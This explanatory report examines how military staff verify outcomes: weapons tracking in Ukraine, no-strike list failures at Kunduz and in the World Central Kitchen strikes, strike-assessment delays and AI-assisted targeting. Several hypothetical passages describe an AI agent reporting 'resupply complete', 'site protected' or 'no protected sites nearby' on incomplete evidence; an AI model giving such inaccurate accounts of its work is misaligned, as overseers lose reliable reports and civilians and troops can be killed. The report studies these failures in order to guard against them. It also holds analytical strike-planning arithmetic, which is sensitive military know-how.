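Between February 2022 and June 2026, US commitments of weapons and military services to Ukraine passed $68.2 billion, but the value delivered may be lower and is not public, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon tries to track each item of its most sensitive equipment, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, by requiring inventories by serial number. Its database marks an item as delinquent if nobody has inventoried it within 90 days of its entry or within 365 days of the last inventory.

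Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024) reported that in June 2023 inventories were late for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of weapons in Ukraine subject to enhanced end-use monitoring, or 59 percent. The Pentagon inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that by May 2024 the late share had fallen to 12 percent, worth $200 million. That is about 8 percent of the $2.61 billion total, so the 12 percent probably counts items instead of dollars, and the improvement by value would be even larger.

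Most of the progress came from asking the recipient. Ukrainian forces began sending quarterly lists of serial numbers, which gave US officials information on thousands more items. The officials also removed items from the late list once Ukraine reported them fired, lost or destroyed. The lower rate therefore reflects more complete records and doesn't show that Americans had seen the weapons.

A late inventory isn't evidence of theft. Task & Purpose pointed out that the first evaluation did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons. Two-thirds of the items whose inventories were late in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and the inspector general's staff judged that Ukrainian troops had probably fired many of them. Inspectors also had trouble reaching the rest. Defense One's *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine* (2024) reports that one inspector covered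 several logistics hubs in a neighboring country and that a Pentagon rule kept inspectors away from the front.

Comparing lists exposed both undercounting and overcounting. Ukrainian units had reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired and later found that they still had them. Ukrainian lists also included serial numbers missing from the US database, so those weapons had arrived without being recorded there. Another country had permission to send a batch of Stinger missiles and launcher grips, and the database listed them as Ukraine's. But 99 percent had no inventory information, and a US official in the sending country believed they had never left. An agent relying on the database would have counted these missiles as delivered because their transfer had been approved.

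Weapons sent through other countries were the weakest part of the system. In a sample of 175, only 54 had a recorded inventory at the handover, and 52 had no inventory at all. Of 141 sampled weapons that came directly from the United States, officials had entered 137 in the database within 45 days. The main reason for the difference was that US offices often did not learn that an ally had shipped anything.

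As of mid-2026, US European Command reported no credible evidence of diversion, according to the Lead Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the command does not count battlefield capture as diversion and the places where weapons are most likely to go missing are the hardest to visit. The State Department bureau that equips Ukraine's police and border guards cannot send its staff near the front. It relies on partners for second inspections there and has had no outside monitor since March 2023. Oversight of civilian aid was stronger, with one outside monitor making 91 visits to humanitarian programs in the quarter. The most recent public late-inventory rate seems to be from May 2024.

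Similar gaps exist outside Ukraine. In November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the closely monitored weapons in Israel, down from 69 percent before the Gaza war, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). As in Ukraine, investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions.

### When 40 of 60 cases arrive

Suppose an agent arranges a resupply flight to an isolated platoon. The platoon uses 15 cases of water and five of radio batteries a day, so it asks for 45 cases of water and 15 of batteries to last three days. Six cargo drones carry ten cases each. When the sixth drone signals that it has released its load, the agent reports "resupply complete".

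Under the acceptance gate, that report is only a claim, and the drones' records show only that they released something. Five of the six location tags then transmit from the drop zone, which suggests 50 cases arrived, but a loader had attached two tags to the same crate. Overhead video shows four crates. The platoon's sergeant, who has not seen the order, counts 40 cases, all water, and finds that four have burst.

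| Stage | Water | Batteries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Dispatched | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Released | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Arrived and counted | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Usable | 36 | 0 | 36 |

A yes-or-no status would mislead staff either way. If they mark the task complete, they will plan the next flight for three days later, and the platoon's radios will probably fail before then. Staff could then mistake its silence for a sign that it has everything it needs. If they mark the task failed and simply resend the delivery, they will risk all six drones again to bring 45 more cases of water, most of which the platoon doesn't need.

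"Sixty-seven percent delivered" is better, but it still suggests two days of supplies. For goods that people need together, the useful number is the supply of whichever will run out first:

days covered = min(*uᵢ* / *dᵢ*)

Here *uᵢ* is the usable quantity of item *i* that arrived and *dᵢ* is the quantity used each day. The water lasts 36 / 15 = 2.4 days, but no usable batteries arrived (0 / 5 = 0 days), so the delivery covers zero days of full operation.

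The gate should therefore track the quantity of each item at each stage, with the evidence for it. A supply officer can accept the 36 usable cases of water immediately and leave the entry for batteries open. If nobody can reach the platoon for a count, the quantity received is UNKNOWN, even if the video shows four crates. After the count, ordinary software can calculate the shortfall and draft a request for it. A person should approve the new flight, because whatever brought down or diverted the first two loads may still be there.

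The two missing crates also need their own record. The inspector general's staff were told that an item is "lost" when nobody can account for it and nobody knows it to have been destroyed. An agent could easily blur the difference between lost and destroyed by writing off both crates. Batteries in a ravine are only a nuisance, but if the crates had held missiles or coded radios, someone would have to search for them or assume the enemy had them.

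## Confirming a deconfliction measure before anyone relies on it

Staff have to confirm a deconfliction measure before the dangerous action begins, because people's lives depend on it working the first time. An aid convoy may drive out relying on the measure, or artillery may fire through airspace that someone has called empty. If staff wrongly accept a report that a strike or delivery is complete, they can often correct the mistake with a second strike or another flight.

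A deconfliction measure is meant to keep something from happening, such as fire on a protected clinic or friendly aircraft entering airspace that should be clear. Overhead imagery can't show whether a clinic is protected, because one that every unit has on its map looks the same as one that no unit knows about. A quiet month also proves little, because there may have been no targets nearby. Staff have to check what prevents these events, mainly the firing units' lists, displays and orders.

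### From a reported location to the trigger

In an earlier example, a staff officer added an aid clinic to the protected list while a drone unit was still using the previous night's copy. Five things have to happen for the clinic to be safe.

| Step | What confirms it | What can be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| The aid group reports the location | The receiving office reads the coordinates back, and they fall on the right building | A "message sent" notice |
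| Staff put the clinic on the no-strike list | A search of the list finds it | A form awaiting approval |
| The list reaches every unit that could fire | Each unit names the version it has | An email to the units' headquarters |
| Each unit's own system shows the clinic | A search on that system finds it | The same search at headquarters |
| Someone checks the aimpoint before firing | A record of the aimpoint and the list version | A check of the target named in the order |

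When an agent sends the notification, its tool returns "sent", and the agent may then report "site protected". But it has evidence only for the first step, and that evidence is incomplete until someone confirms that the coordinates are right.

The later steps have more chances to fail because each unit must complete them separately. Suppose each step works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent. For one unit, all five steps work 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, of the time. If six units could fire on the clinic, the first two steps happen once and the last three happen six times, for a total of 20 steps. The chance that all 20 work is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. Real failures often share a cause, which would raise that figure, but a single unit with an old list can destroy the clinic.

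The US rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which newer editions may have replaced. Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and aid offices in a shared intelligence database. The instruction calls for each building's outline and how long its occupants expect to stay, and warns of common errors such as coordinates that point to the middle of the city. A command may list a site before verifying it, which makes sense because wrongly protecting a warehouse for a day usually does less harm than shelling a clinic.

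The restricted target list is a separate document. It contains lawful military targets that units may attack only in certain ways, so an agent that put a hospital on it would be labeling the hospital a military target.

Commanders must pass the no-strike list down to every level, and staff must check each target against the latest version before an attack. But the instruction's no-strike rules don't require a firing unit to acknowledge an update, so a headquarters could send every update on time without learning who had loaded it.

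### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

Early that morning, a US AC-130 gunship, a plane that circles its target and fires cannon from its side, attacked the Doctors Without Borders (MSF) trauma center in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Forty-two people died, according to KPBS (2016), though the US government relied mainly on MSF for that figure. The crew thought they were attacking a Taliban-held compound about 400 meters away.

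The military had received the Kunduz hospital's location. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reported that General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, confirmed that the hospital was on the no-strike list. The Washington Times (2016) reported that an operations center officer remembered seeing a paper with the hospital's coordinates at least two days before the attack.

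The information never reached the crew. The staff who planned the retaking of Kunduz had left the no-strike list out of the plan stored in the aircraft's computers. The gunship had also taken off 69 minutes early for an emergency elsewhere, so nobody had briefed the crew. Connecticut Public (2015) reported that commanders then sent the gunship to Kunduz, and that an equipment fault kept it from transmitting video or messages.

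The crew's headquarters at Bagram had one more chance to catch the mistake. A minute before firing, the crew sent it the coordinates of the target. The headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital, General John Campbell said in The Washington Times (2015).

The last step in the table therefore has to use the aimpoint. Afghan forces had supplied the correct coordinates for the compound, and the American team on the ground had relayed them, so checking the ordered target against the list would presumably have found no problem. A program could have matched the crew's coordinates with the hospital in less than a second, but someone would still have had to read the warning and reach the crew within a minute.

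According to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), the aircrew circled for more than an hour and repeatedly asked the ground team whether this was the right building. The air controller who answered could not see the building, so his answers added no evidence. The ground commander authorized the strike after hearing machine-gun fire in the area, although nobody was firing from the hospital.

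The attack continued for about 19 minutes after the first warnings. According to a summary by CENTCOM, the US command for the region, firing began at about 2:08 a.m. and warnings that the hospital was under attack began at about 2:19. It was unclear at first who was attacking, and the warnings had to pass through several levels of command. The firing stopped at about 2:38. If the hospital's staff had been able to call someone in direct contact with the crew, perhaps two-thirds of the attack would have been prevented.

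A team under Major General William Hickman conducted the official inquiry, published as U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but concluded that the attack was not a war crime, while MSF said it was. When the report came out, MSF was still asking how the Afghan description of the target matched its hospital and whether anyone had been watching the compound. Both sides accept that the military had the hospital's location, so the dispute is mainly about blame.

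### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 1 April 2024

World Central Kitchen, a food charity, was moving aid from a jetty on the Gaza coast to a warehouse when Israeli drones struck three of its vehicles and killed seven workers. The most detailed public inquiry into the strikes is the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) by Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin. He had no power to compel evidence, but he interviewed senior Israeli officers and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound.

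In its requests, the charity listed the vehicles, route and staff, with photographs. An Israeli liaison office approved the mission and sent the details to the military's Southern Command. But the main order dealt mostly with the jetty, and an annex covering the convoy's movements followed several hours later. The details never reached the brigade controlling the strikes or its drone operator. The vehicles also had logos on their roofs as a separate safeguard, but the drone cameras could not pick them up in the dark.

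When a local guard on one of the trucks fired into the air, the brigade's officers concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. The brigade asked the liaison office about the gunmen. The office had no direct line to the convoy, so it contacted the charity's headquarters in the United States, which eventually reached a worker at the warehouse by WhatsApp. He replied that the guards had "fake guns". Binskin could not establish the exact times, but the exchange seems to have continued after the first strike.

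Commanders refused a first request to strike because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks. The division commander then ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. Once the charity's vehicles had left the warehouse, the brigade's staff decided the situation had changed and the order no longer covered them. Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza* reports that operators considered the humanitarian mission over when the trucks entered the warehouse, but the aid workers still had to drive home. Three strikes hit them over four minutes as survivors moved from one vehicle to the next, and the brigade didn't check again who was inside before the second or third.

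The Israeli military closed the case in August 2026 without a criminal investigation. Its account, in the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026), differs from Binskin's in several ways:

- **The route.** The military lists the vehicles' departure from the agreed route among the reasons they looked hostile. Binskin found that the brigade had decided to strike before they turned, so the turn made no difference.
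- **The calls.** The military says attempts to reach the charity during the half hour of tracking were unsuccessful. Binskin found that the liaison office did get through to the charity, though probably too late.
- **The plan.** The military acknowledges "serious failures" in how its officers identified the vehicles but doesn't mention that the convoy's details never reached the brigade, which its own first investigation had found.

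World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects the military's account and says the IDF knew the team's movements, identities and activities in advance. Southern Command and the liaison office did know, but if Binskin is right, the people who fired apparently did not. The charity also says its team was unarmed, which is compatible with Binskin's finding that locally hired guards had guns. In *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes* (Abushamala, 2026), the dismissed officer who ordered the strikes still claims that an armed man got into one of the vehicles. The military has said the supposed weapon was a bag. In *José Andrés’ New Message on the IDF Strike* (Andrés, 2026), the charity's founder says he wants all the video and audio published. The audio could show what the brigade knew when it fired, which the silent video can't.

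### Humanitarian notification in 2025 and 2026

Notification systems have the same basic design in most wars. An aid group sends the coordinates of its buildings and the details of each journey to a liaison office, often through the UN, and the office passes them to the armed forces. Plain notification only informs the forces, while coordination also requires them to approve the journey. Aid groups in Gaza have used coordination for their riskier movements, and still did in 2025, when UN staff had to wait overnight for permission to collect the trucks at Kerem Shalom.

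Approval can give aid workers too much confidence, because it shows that one office has agreed to the journey, but the soldiers along the road may know nothing about it. The Israeli military's August 2026 decisions describe several cases where troops lacked such information. In November 2023, troops at a checkpoint did not know that an MSF convoy had received final approval. The convoy waited, turned back without permission and came under warning fire that may have killed two people. In February 2024, troops fired a shell into an MSF building, killing two women, because they lacked the latest information about who used it. MSF's sign was on the front of the building, and the troops were behind it. MSF Australia's *Statement on Israeli Military’s decision to deny a criminal investigation* (2026) rejects the military's reviews of these deaths and demands an independent one.

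The deadliest of the five incidents shows that markings can also fail to prevent an attack. In March 2025, Israeli troops near Rafah fired on ambulances, a fire truck and a UN vehicle, killing 15 people. The military first said the vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals. Video later showed them driving slowly with lights flashing and logos visible, according to PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*. The military has opened a criminal investigation. It says the troops received a report of five vehicles approaching at high speed before the second of the three shootings, but it does not say whether the report identified them as rescue vehicles.

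After the World Central Kitchen strikes, the Israeli military changed its approval rules for strikes and set up a joint cell where aid groups and officers meet daily and weekly. Binskin noted that the cell does not coordinate operations as they happen. He recommended live communication with convoys, markers visible at night and shared GPS positions for the vehicles. It is unclear from the August 2026 decisions whether the military has adopted any of these. Little is public about how the military now handles the requests it receives.

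### Tests of whether a unit will hold its fire

The most direct test is to search the firing unit's own system, rather than headquarters' copy, for the protected site. The search should use the building's outline and the weapon's danger radius, because a bomb can land 80 meters from a hospital's listed point and still hit a ward.

A search that finds no protected sites near a target needs extra care, because the list may be out of date, the coordinates may be in the wrong format, or the search may have failed. An agent could report "no protected sites nearby" in any of these cases, as it would if there were none. Staff can catch some of these errors by including in every search a hospital they know is on the list. If the results omit the hospital, the search is broken. An old list may still include the hospital, so the unit's system should also report the list's version.

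The people who would fire have to acknowledge the order themselves. "Received" shows only that a message arrived, so they should read back the location and when the order ends. The division commander's order near the warehouse reached the brigade, but the staff there decided for themselves that it had lapsed. An order to hold fire until the liaison office confirmed that every vehicle was back would have been harder to misread. At each shift change, the new crew should also acknowledge the order.

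For airspace, the best evidence is seeing each aircraft leave. An empty radar screen is weaker evidence because radar may miss a small drone or a helicopter behind a hill. Staff can list every aircraft that entered, close the area to new ones, and cross each off when radar shows that it has left or an observer sees it leave. A pilot's call of "leaving now" doesn't confirm this, because it reports only an intention.

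Every confirmation also needs an expiry time. Suppose units hold fire within a distance *R* of a convoy's last confirmed position. If the weapon endangers people within *r*, the position may be wrong by *e*, and the convoy's top speed is *v*, the confirmation is good for

*T* = (*R* − *r* − *e*) / *v*.

A circle with a two-kilometer radius around the vehicles' last reported position protects them for 3.3 minutes, assuming a 300-meter danger radius, a 50-meter position error and a speed of 500 meters a minute (30 km/h). If the vehicles sent their GPS position every minute, a radius of 850 meters would be enough. Protecting the planned route for the whole evening fails when drivers change their route, as the World Central Kitchen team did.

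Airspace confirmations can expire even faster. A jet flying at 900 km/h covers 15 kilometers a minute, so if radar has checked only 30 kilometers around the area, a report that the airspace is clear is reliable for only two minutes. A clinic doesn't move, so its entry may stay valid until the list, the software or the crew changes.

When a confirmation expires, the people it covered may still be in the area. Units should keep holding fire until someone finds the convoy or confirms that everyone has reached safety, and should widen the area if the convoy may have moved.

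### Hold until confirmed

The safest default is to hold when an agent reports "airspace clear" or "site protected" without confirmation, because under the acceptance gate such a report is only a claim. The guns do not fire until the airspace check is done, and the convoy stays parked until the units along its route have acknowledged it. A lost message then delays the mission instead of endangering a pilot or aid worker who has no way of knowing that it went astray.

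Firing units need the same rule, because a unit that never received a notice can't know that it should hold fire. If the no-strike list is missing or out of date, or the liaison office hasn't answered, the unit doesn't fire. This rule would have stopped the gunship at Kunduz, whose crew had no list. It would also have stopped the strikes on the World Central Kitchen vehicles, where, by the Israeli military's account, officers tried to verify who was inside, failed, and fired anyway.

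The serious objection is that troops may be under attack while staff wait for an answer. The soldiers who shelled the MSF building were on an exposed road near Hamas positions and believed someone could attack them from its windows. If they had been right, a rule that made them wait could have led to deaths. An enemy could also jam the data link to keep units from firing.

US rules already let troops taking fire from a protected site shoot back without waiting for anyone to change the list, and troops also keep the right of self-defense. A hold covers only one place and one kind of attack, so they can still use smoke, move to cover or fire on other positions. Jamming need not stop everything either, because a list of hospitals loaded that morning is still useful, although a convoy's position from that morning no longer is.

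In both cases there was also time to check. The gunship circled for more than an hour, and Afghan forces were still more than five miles from their objective when it fired, according to Bangor Daily News (2016). The Israeli drones tracked the aid workers for about half an hour. Two cases aren't enough to tell how often troops have that much time, and in some ambushes they will have only seconds. Preparation helps most in those ambushes. Software can test every unit's list throughout the day, so that staff only have to check the aimpoint when troops call for support.

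Some troops will still be hurt while waiting, whatever the procedure. A commander should be able to override the hold, but only by stating where the fire is coming from and who can see it. An agent should not be able to supply either of these details. At Kunduz, the commander had heard gunfire, but his air controller couldn't see the building that the gunship was about to attack.

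## What waiting for confirmation costs

An agent can report a strike successful within seconds, but a judgement that staff can rely on may take an hour or a week. The time between an action and an accepted judgement of its effect is called the confirmation latency. During that time, targets can escape, and missions that depend on the result must either wait or proceed on an unconfirmed report. Shortening the wait usually means accepting weaker evidence or tying up sensors that other units need.

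### Where the time goes

After a strike, staff have to assign a sensor, move it to where it can see the target, and wait for smoke or cloud to clear. An analyst then reads the pictures, someone combines them with other sources, and the result has to reach the person who needs it. Under US joint guidance, each command sets its own deadlines for damage reports. Few figures have been published for how long each step takes, and those come from the unusual cases described earlier.

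| Part of the wait | What slows it | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a sensor | Other requests for the same sensor | None apparent |
| Reaching the target | Distance, or a satellite's orbit | About a week between radar satellite passes over Gaza |
| Getting a clear view | Smoke, dust or cloud | None apparent |
| Reading the pictures | The number of pictures and how hard they are to interpret | Minutes to spot possible civilian casualties in the Kabul video; four hours for the fastest radar damage map of Gaza |
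| Combining sources | The slowest source | Up to 12 days for a second radar look to confirm 64 percent of detections in Gaza |
| Passing on the result | Levels of command | 19 minutes from the first warnings at Kunduz until the gunship stopped firing |

These times can't be added up into a typical wait, because they cover drones, satellites and an urgent order to stop firing, and because parts of the wait overlap. The invented times below show how the parts would overlap if staff had used a drone and a signals receiver to check the radar strike in the opening example.

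| Step | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Staff request a drone and get one | 0312 | 0320 |
| The drone flies 60 km to the site | 0320 | 0332 |
| Smoke clears from the shed | 0312 | 0330 |
| The drone films the site and an analyst reads the video | 0332 | 0347 |
| Signals analysts listen for the radar and report | 0312 | 0355 |
| An assessor combines the two reports | 0355 | 0400 |
| The result reaches the transport planner | 0400 | 0405 |

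The whole process takes 53 minutes, and the answer arrives just as the radar detects the transports. A drone already overhead would save the 20 minutes spent requesting one and flying it there, but the planner would still get the combined result at 0405, because smoke would hide the shed until 0330 and the assessor would have to wait for the signals report at 0355. The signals analysts could listen for less time, but then the radar's silence would be even weaker evidence.

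An analyst can report bad news before every source is in. By 0347 the video would show that the wreckage contained no radar. If the analyst sent that finding straight to the planner, it would arrive at 0352, eight minutes before the transports were due.

### Two weapons at once, or one and a look

A commander who doesn't have time to wait for confirmation can fire two weapons at once. The alternative, which operations researchers call shoot-look-shoot, is to fire one, check the result and fire again only if the target survived. Glazebrook and Washburn (2004) give the basic comparison in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*. If each weapon has a 0.9 chance of destroying the target, both policies destroy it 99 percent of the time, but shoot-look-shoot uses 1.1 weapons on average instead of two.

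If each weapon has a 0.7 chance of success, firing two at once succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Firing one, checking the result, and firing a second only if the first failed gives the same probability, 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, but uses an average of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 weapons instead of two. This assumes that the check is accurate and that the target doesn't move.

Suppose that a share *e* of surviving targets escape during the look, and that staff don't fire a second weapon at a target they know has left. The chance of destroying the target falls to 0.7 + 0.21(1 − *e*), and the average number of weapons falls to 1 + 0.3(1 − *e*). Let *V* be the target's value in weapons, meaning the number of weapons a commander would give up to be sure of destroying it. Looking is better when the weapons it saves are worth more than the targets it loses:

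0.7 + 0.3*e* > 0.21*eV*, or *V* < (0.7 + 0.3*e*) / (0.21*e*).

| Policy | Target destroyed | Average weapons | Looking is better if the target is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weapons at once | 91% | 2 | n/a |
| Look, no escapes | 91% | 1.30 | Any value |
| Look, 10% of survivors escape | 88.9% | 1.27 | About 35 weapons |
| Look, half of survivors escape | 80.5% | 1.15 | About 8 weapons |
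| Look, all survivors escape | 70% | 1.00 | About 5 weapons |
| Look calls 20% of survivors destroyed, no escapes | 86.8% | 1.24 | About 18 weapons |
| Look calls 20% of survivors destroyed, 10% escape | 85.1% | 1.22 | About 13 weapons |

Under these assumptions, firing two weapons at once is never justified against a truck worth three weapons, even if every surviving truck would escape. It is justified against an air-defense launcher worth 50 weapons if at least about 7 percent of surviving launchers would escape.

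The escape share depends on how long looking takes. If half of the surviving launchers leave within 30 minutes, and the same fraction of those remaining leaves each minute, the share that has escaped after *t* minutes is 1 − 0.5^(*t*/30). For a launcher worth 20 weapons, looking is better only if it takes less than about eight and a half minutes. If it takes 53 minutes, as in the timetable, 71 percent of survivors will have left, and looking is better only for targets worth less than about six weapons. A bridge can't leave, so staff can take days to look at it, provided nobody repairs or uses it in the meantime.

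Firing two weapons at once also helps less if a single fault can make both fail. Glazebrook and Washburn assume that shots succeed or fail independently, but two bombs aimed at the same wrong coordinates will both miss. Suppose the coordinates are wrong 10 percent of the time and a correctly aimed weapon has a 0.78 chance of success, which again gives about 0.7 overall. Firing two at once then succeeds only 86 percent of the time. Looking after the first shot raises the figure to 93 percent if the look also finds the right coordinates, again with 1.3 weapons on average. In the jammer example, a second missile fired alongside the first would also have hit the grain store.

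Looking also has a price, because a drone watching one target can't watch another. In one of Glazebrook and Washburn's examples, leaving the target alive costs 64 units and each look costs 8. One kind of weapon costs 8 and works half the time, while a cheaper kind costs 3 and works one time in five. The best policy is to fire one of each, look, and repeat until the target is destroyed, at an average total cost of 31.67. If the target has less than about a 23 percent chance of still being alive, the best choice is to stop without looking again, because another look costs more than it is likely to gain. (In a narrow band around 25 percent, one more cheap shot is best.)

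They also prove that when a force has many identical targets, a limited number of identical weapons and unreliable reports, it destroys the most targets on average by firing each weapon at the target most likely to still be alive. Staff would need a realistic probability that each target is still alive, including targets that nobody can label CONFIRMED.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes weapons and targets but not the people who live nearby. Firing two weapons at once at each of 100 targets means about 70 of the second weapons explode at targets already destroyed. Checking after the first strike would reduce the number of second weapons from 100 to about 30 and give staff a chance to notice that a family has come into the yard. But the delay also gives rescuers time to arrive, and a second strike could hit them.

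Staff can't solve this by treating civilian harm as equivalent to some number of weapons. The law of war forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, so an option in the table may be unlawful even if it has the best score.

Another of Glazebrook and Washburn's examples shows how badly the arithmetic could mislead a commander who forgot this. To allow for opportunities running out, it reduces the value of a kill by 10 percent for each shot that comes before it. Each shot works half the time. A target worth 1 that is certainly alive gets a priority score of 5, while a target worth 4 with only a 20 percent chance of being alive gets 6.25. The next shot should go to the second target, even though it is probably already destroyed. That might be reasonable for a lone launcher in a desert, but not for an apartment block with medics inside.

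The calculation also assumes that the target was worth destroying. In the Kabul strike, the missile destroyed the car, so the strike would count as a success in the model. Singh, in *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*, relays a Financial Times report on the 2026 bombing of a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran. It was unclear whether AI tools played any role. A former senior US defense official said the school may have been on military target lists for years and that someone should have flagged it before the strike. An assessor who checked only whether the building had collapsed would have reported that the strike did the intended damage.

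These models also mostly leave out time. Glazebrook and Washburn note that it usually doesn't matter in them when a target is destroyed, but it matters to transports that have to pass a radar at 0400. The numbers above also leave out the danger to a crew that has to fly back for a second attack. Avoiding that danger is a real advantage of firing two weapons on the first pass.

### How a backlog forms

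Even a quick assessment comes late if it has to wait behind others. In the simplest model of a queue, strikes occur at random moments, and a team assesses them one at a time, with some taking longer than others. If the team can clear μ assessments an hour and λ strikes an hour need one, the average time from strike to finished assessment, in hours, is

*W* = 1 / (μ − λ).

For a team that can clear 40 an hour:

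| Strikes per hour | Average time to finish one | Average number unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 1 |
| 30 | 6 minutes | 3 |
| 38 | 30 minutes | 19 |
| 39 | 1 hour | 39 |
| 40 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

In every row, each assessment takes the team only 90 seconds of work. Going from 38 strikes an hour to 39 adds less than 3 percent to the work but doubles the time it takes to get an assessment, because a team that is almost always busy has little spare time to catch up after a cluster of strikes. Planning for analysts to be busy all the time therefore leads to long waits.

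Real strikes come in waves, which makes the delays worse. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) puts the opening US and Israeli attack on Iran at around 900 missiles in 12 hours, or 75 an hour. Some probably shared targets, but if each missile had needed its own assessment, a team completing 40 an hour would have had 420 waiting after 12 hours, and would have taken more than ten hours to reach the last of them. If the rate had then dropped to 15 missiles an hour, the team would have needed about 17 more hours to catch up.

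A long queue can also make assessments worse, because analysts under pressure hurry, as staff did in the first reviews of the Kabul strike. The target may change while its pictures wait for review, so an assessment that was correct at noon can be wrong when someone reads it at midnight.

### Whether assessment has kept up with strikes

US forces have had trouble confirming the effects of strikes since at least the 1991 Gulf War. *Joint Battle Damage Assessment (JBDA)*, a summary of a five-year test led by the Army, reports that commanders in that war needed more damage assessment than the available intelligence sensors could support. A shortage of trained analysts made the problem worse. The Pentagon's report to Congress on the war called the process difficult, "especially for re-strike decisions".

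The test ended in September 2004. Its staff measured existing practice at the 2002 Ulchi Focus Lens, a US exercise with South Korea, collected data during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and tried improved procedures at the 2003 exercise. Nineteen of the improvements became permanent products for the services. The summary calls the test a success but gives no times from before or after, so it doesn't show whether assessments became faster. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Joint Forces Command recommended ten ways to improve damage assessment, and the test's staff had developed or strongly influenced nine of them. That suggests the problem remained in 2003.

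Singh relays a Pentagon figure of more than 2,000 targets struck by US forces in Iran in the first four days of the 2026 campaign. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 for the first 13 days. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The final total was about 13,500, according to Khaama Press' *First US Inspector General Report Says Iran Campaign Cost $33.4 Billion* (2026).

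| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 days | Over 2,000 | Over 500 |
| First 13 days | About 6,000 | About 460 |
| Remaining 25 days | About 7,500 | About 300 |
| All 38 days | About 13,500 | About 355 |

About 4,000 of these were dynamic targets, which forces attacked in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). Such targets probably escape most often, so slow confirmation does the most harm with them.

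Software has made choosing targets much faster. CSET describes an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays reporter Katrina Manson's account that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterward. Five thousand is ten times the highest daily average of targets struck given above. These figures don't measure how quickly anyone could check the results.

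If the work before a strike gets faster but confirmation does not, confirmation takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose staff need ten hours to find and strike a target and two hours to confirm the result. If software cuts the first part to ten minutes, confirmation goes from a sixth of the total time to 92 percent. Faster planning also means that assessments are needed sooner. CSET suggests that AI tools could shorten the 72 hours that planners have long taken to prepare each day's air missions. An assessment that takes 12 hours can influence a plan made over 72 hours, but not one made over six.

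It isn't publicly known whether damage assessment kept up with the strikes in Iran. Singh lists evaluating strike results among Maven's functions, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Newsmax. Janes quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saying on 2 March that damage assessment would "take some time". On 8 April he said US forces had destroyed around 80 percent of Iran's air defense system by striking 1,500 sites, Shafaq News reported. Somebody must have assessed damage to produce that figure, but it doesn't show how many of the sites anyone checked or how long the checks took. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a daily count of targets still awaiting assessment, which would show whether assessment kept up.

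Related kinds of checking show signs of strain. Manson told GZERO Media that the process leading up to strikes moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. She described an artillery targeter who started as a skeptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff who assess civilian harm by 90 percent, and that CENTCOM's own team is at a third of its earlier strength. These people don't do ordinary damage assessment, but they are among those most likely to notice that a strike destroyed the wrong thing. The early record of AI-assisted targeting gives little reason to think they are needed less. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the first such experiments, in Somalia, reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the technology arrived, though the timing alone doesn't prove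 that AI caused it.

### Ways to shorten the wait

If a sensor is already overhead, no time is spent assigning and moving one. If each strike needs 20 minutes of watching, 75 strikes an hour would require 25 drones on station, not counting those flying to and from base. At 340 strikes a day, spread evenly, five would be enough. But the drones are vulnerable. JNS's *Iran war cost $33 billion as of late June* quotes an inspector general's count of "as many as 30" Reapers damaged or destroyed since the campaign began. It would take fewer resources for an agent to request the look when it drafts the strike order, so that the drone is already on its way when the weapon lands.

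Provisional acceptance lets other staff start work that they can undo, though it doesn't speed up the assessment. A planner might draft tomorrow's routes assuming the radar is gone, while tonight's transports wait for a firm answer. Suppose an early start saves an hour if the provisional judgement is right and wastes two hours if it is wrong. Starting early then saves time on average as long as fewer than a third of provisional judgements are wrong. Estimated damage assessment already gives commanders a similar kind of provisional judgement. The command system should attach the "provisional" label itself, as the gate does with claimed results, and give it an expiry time.

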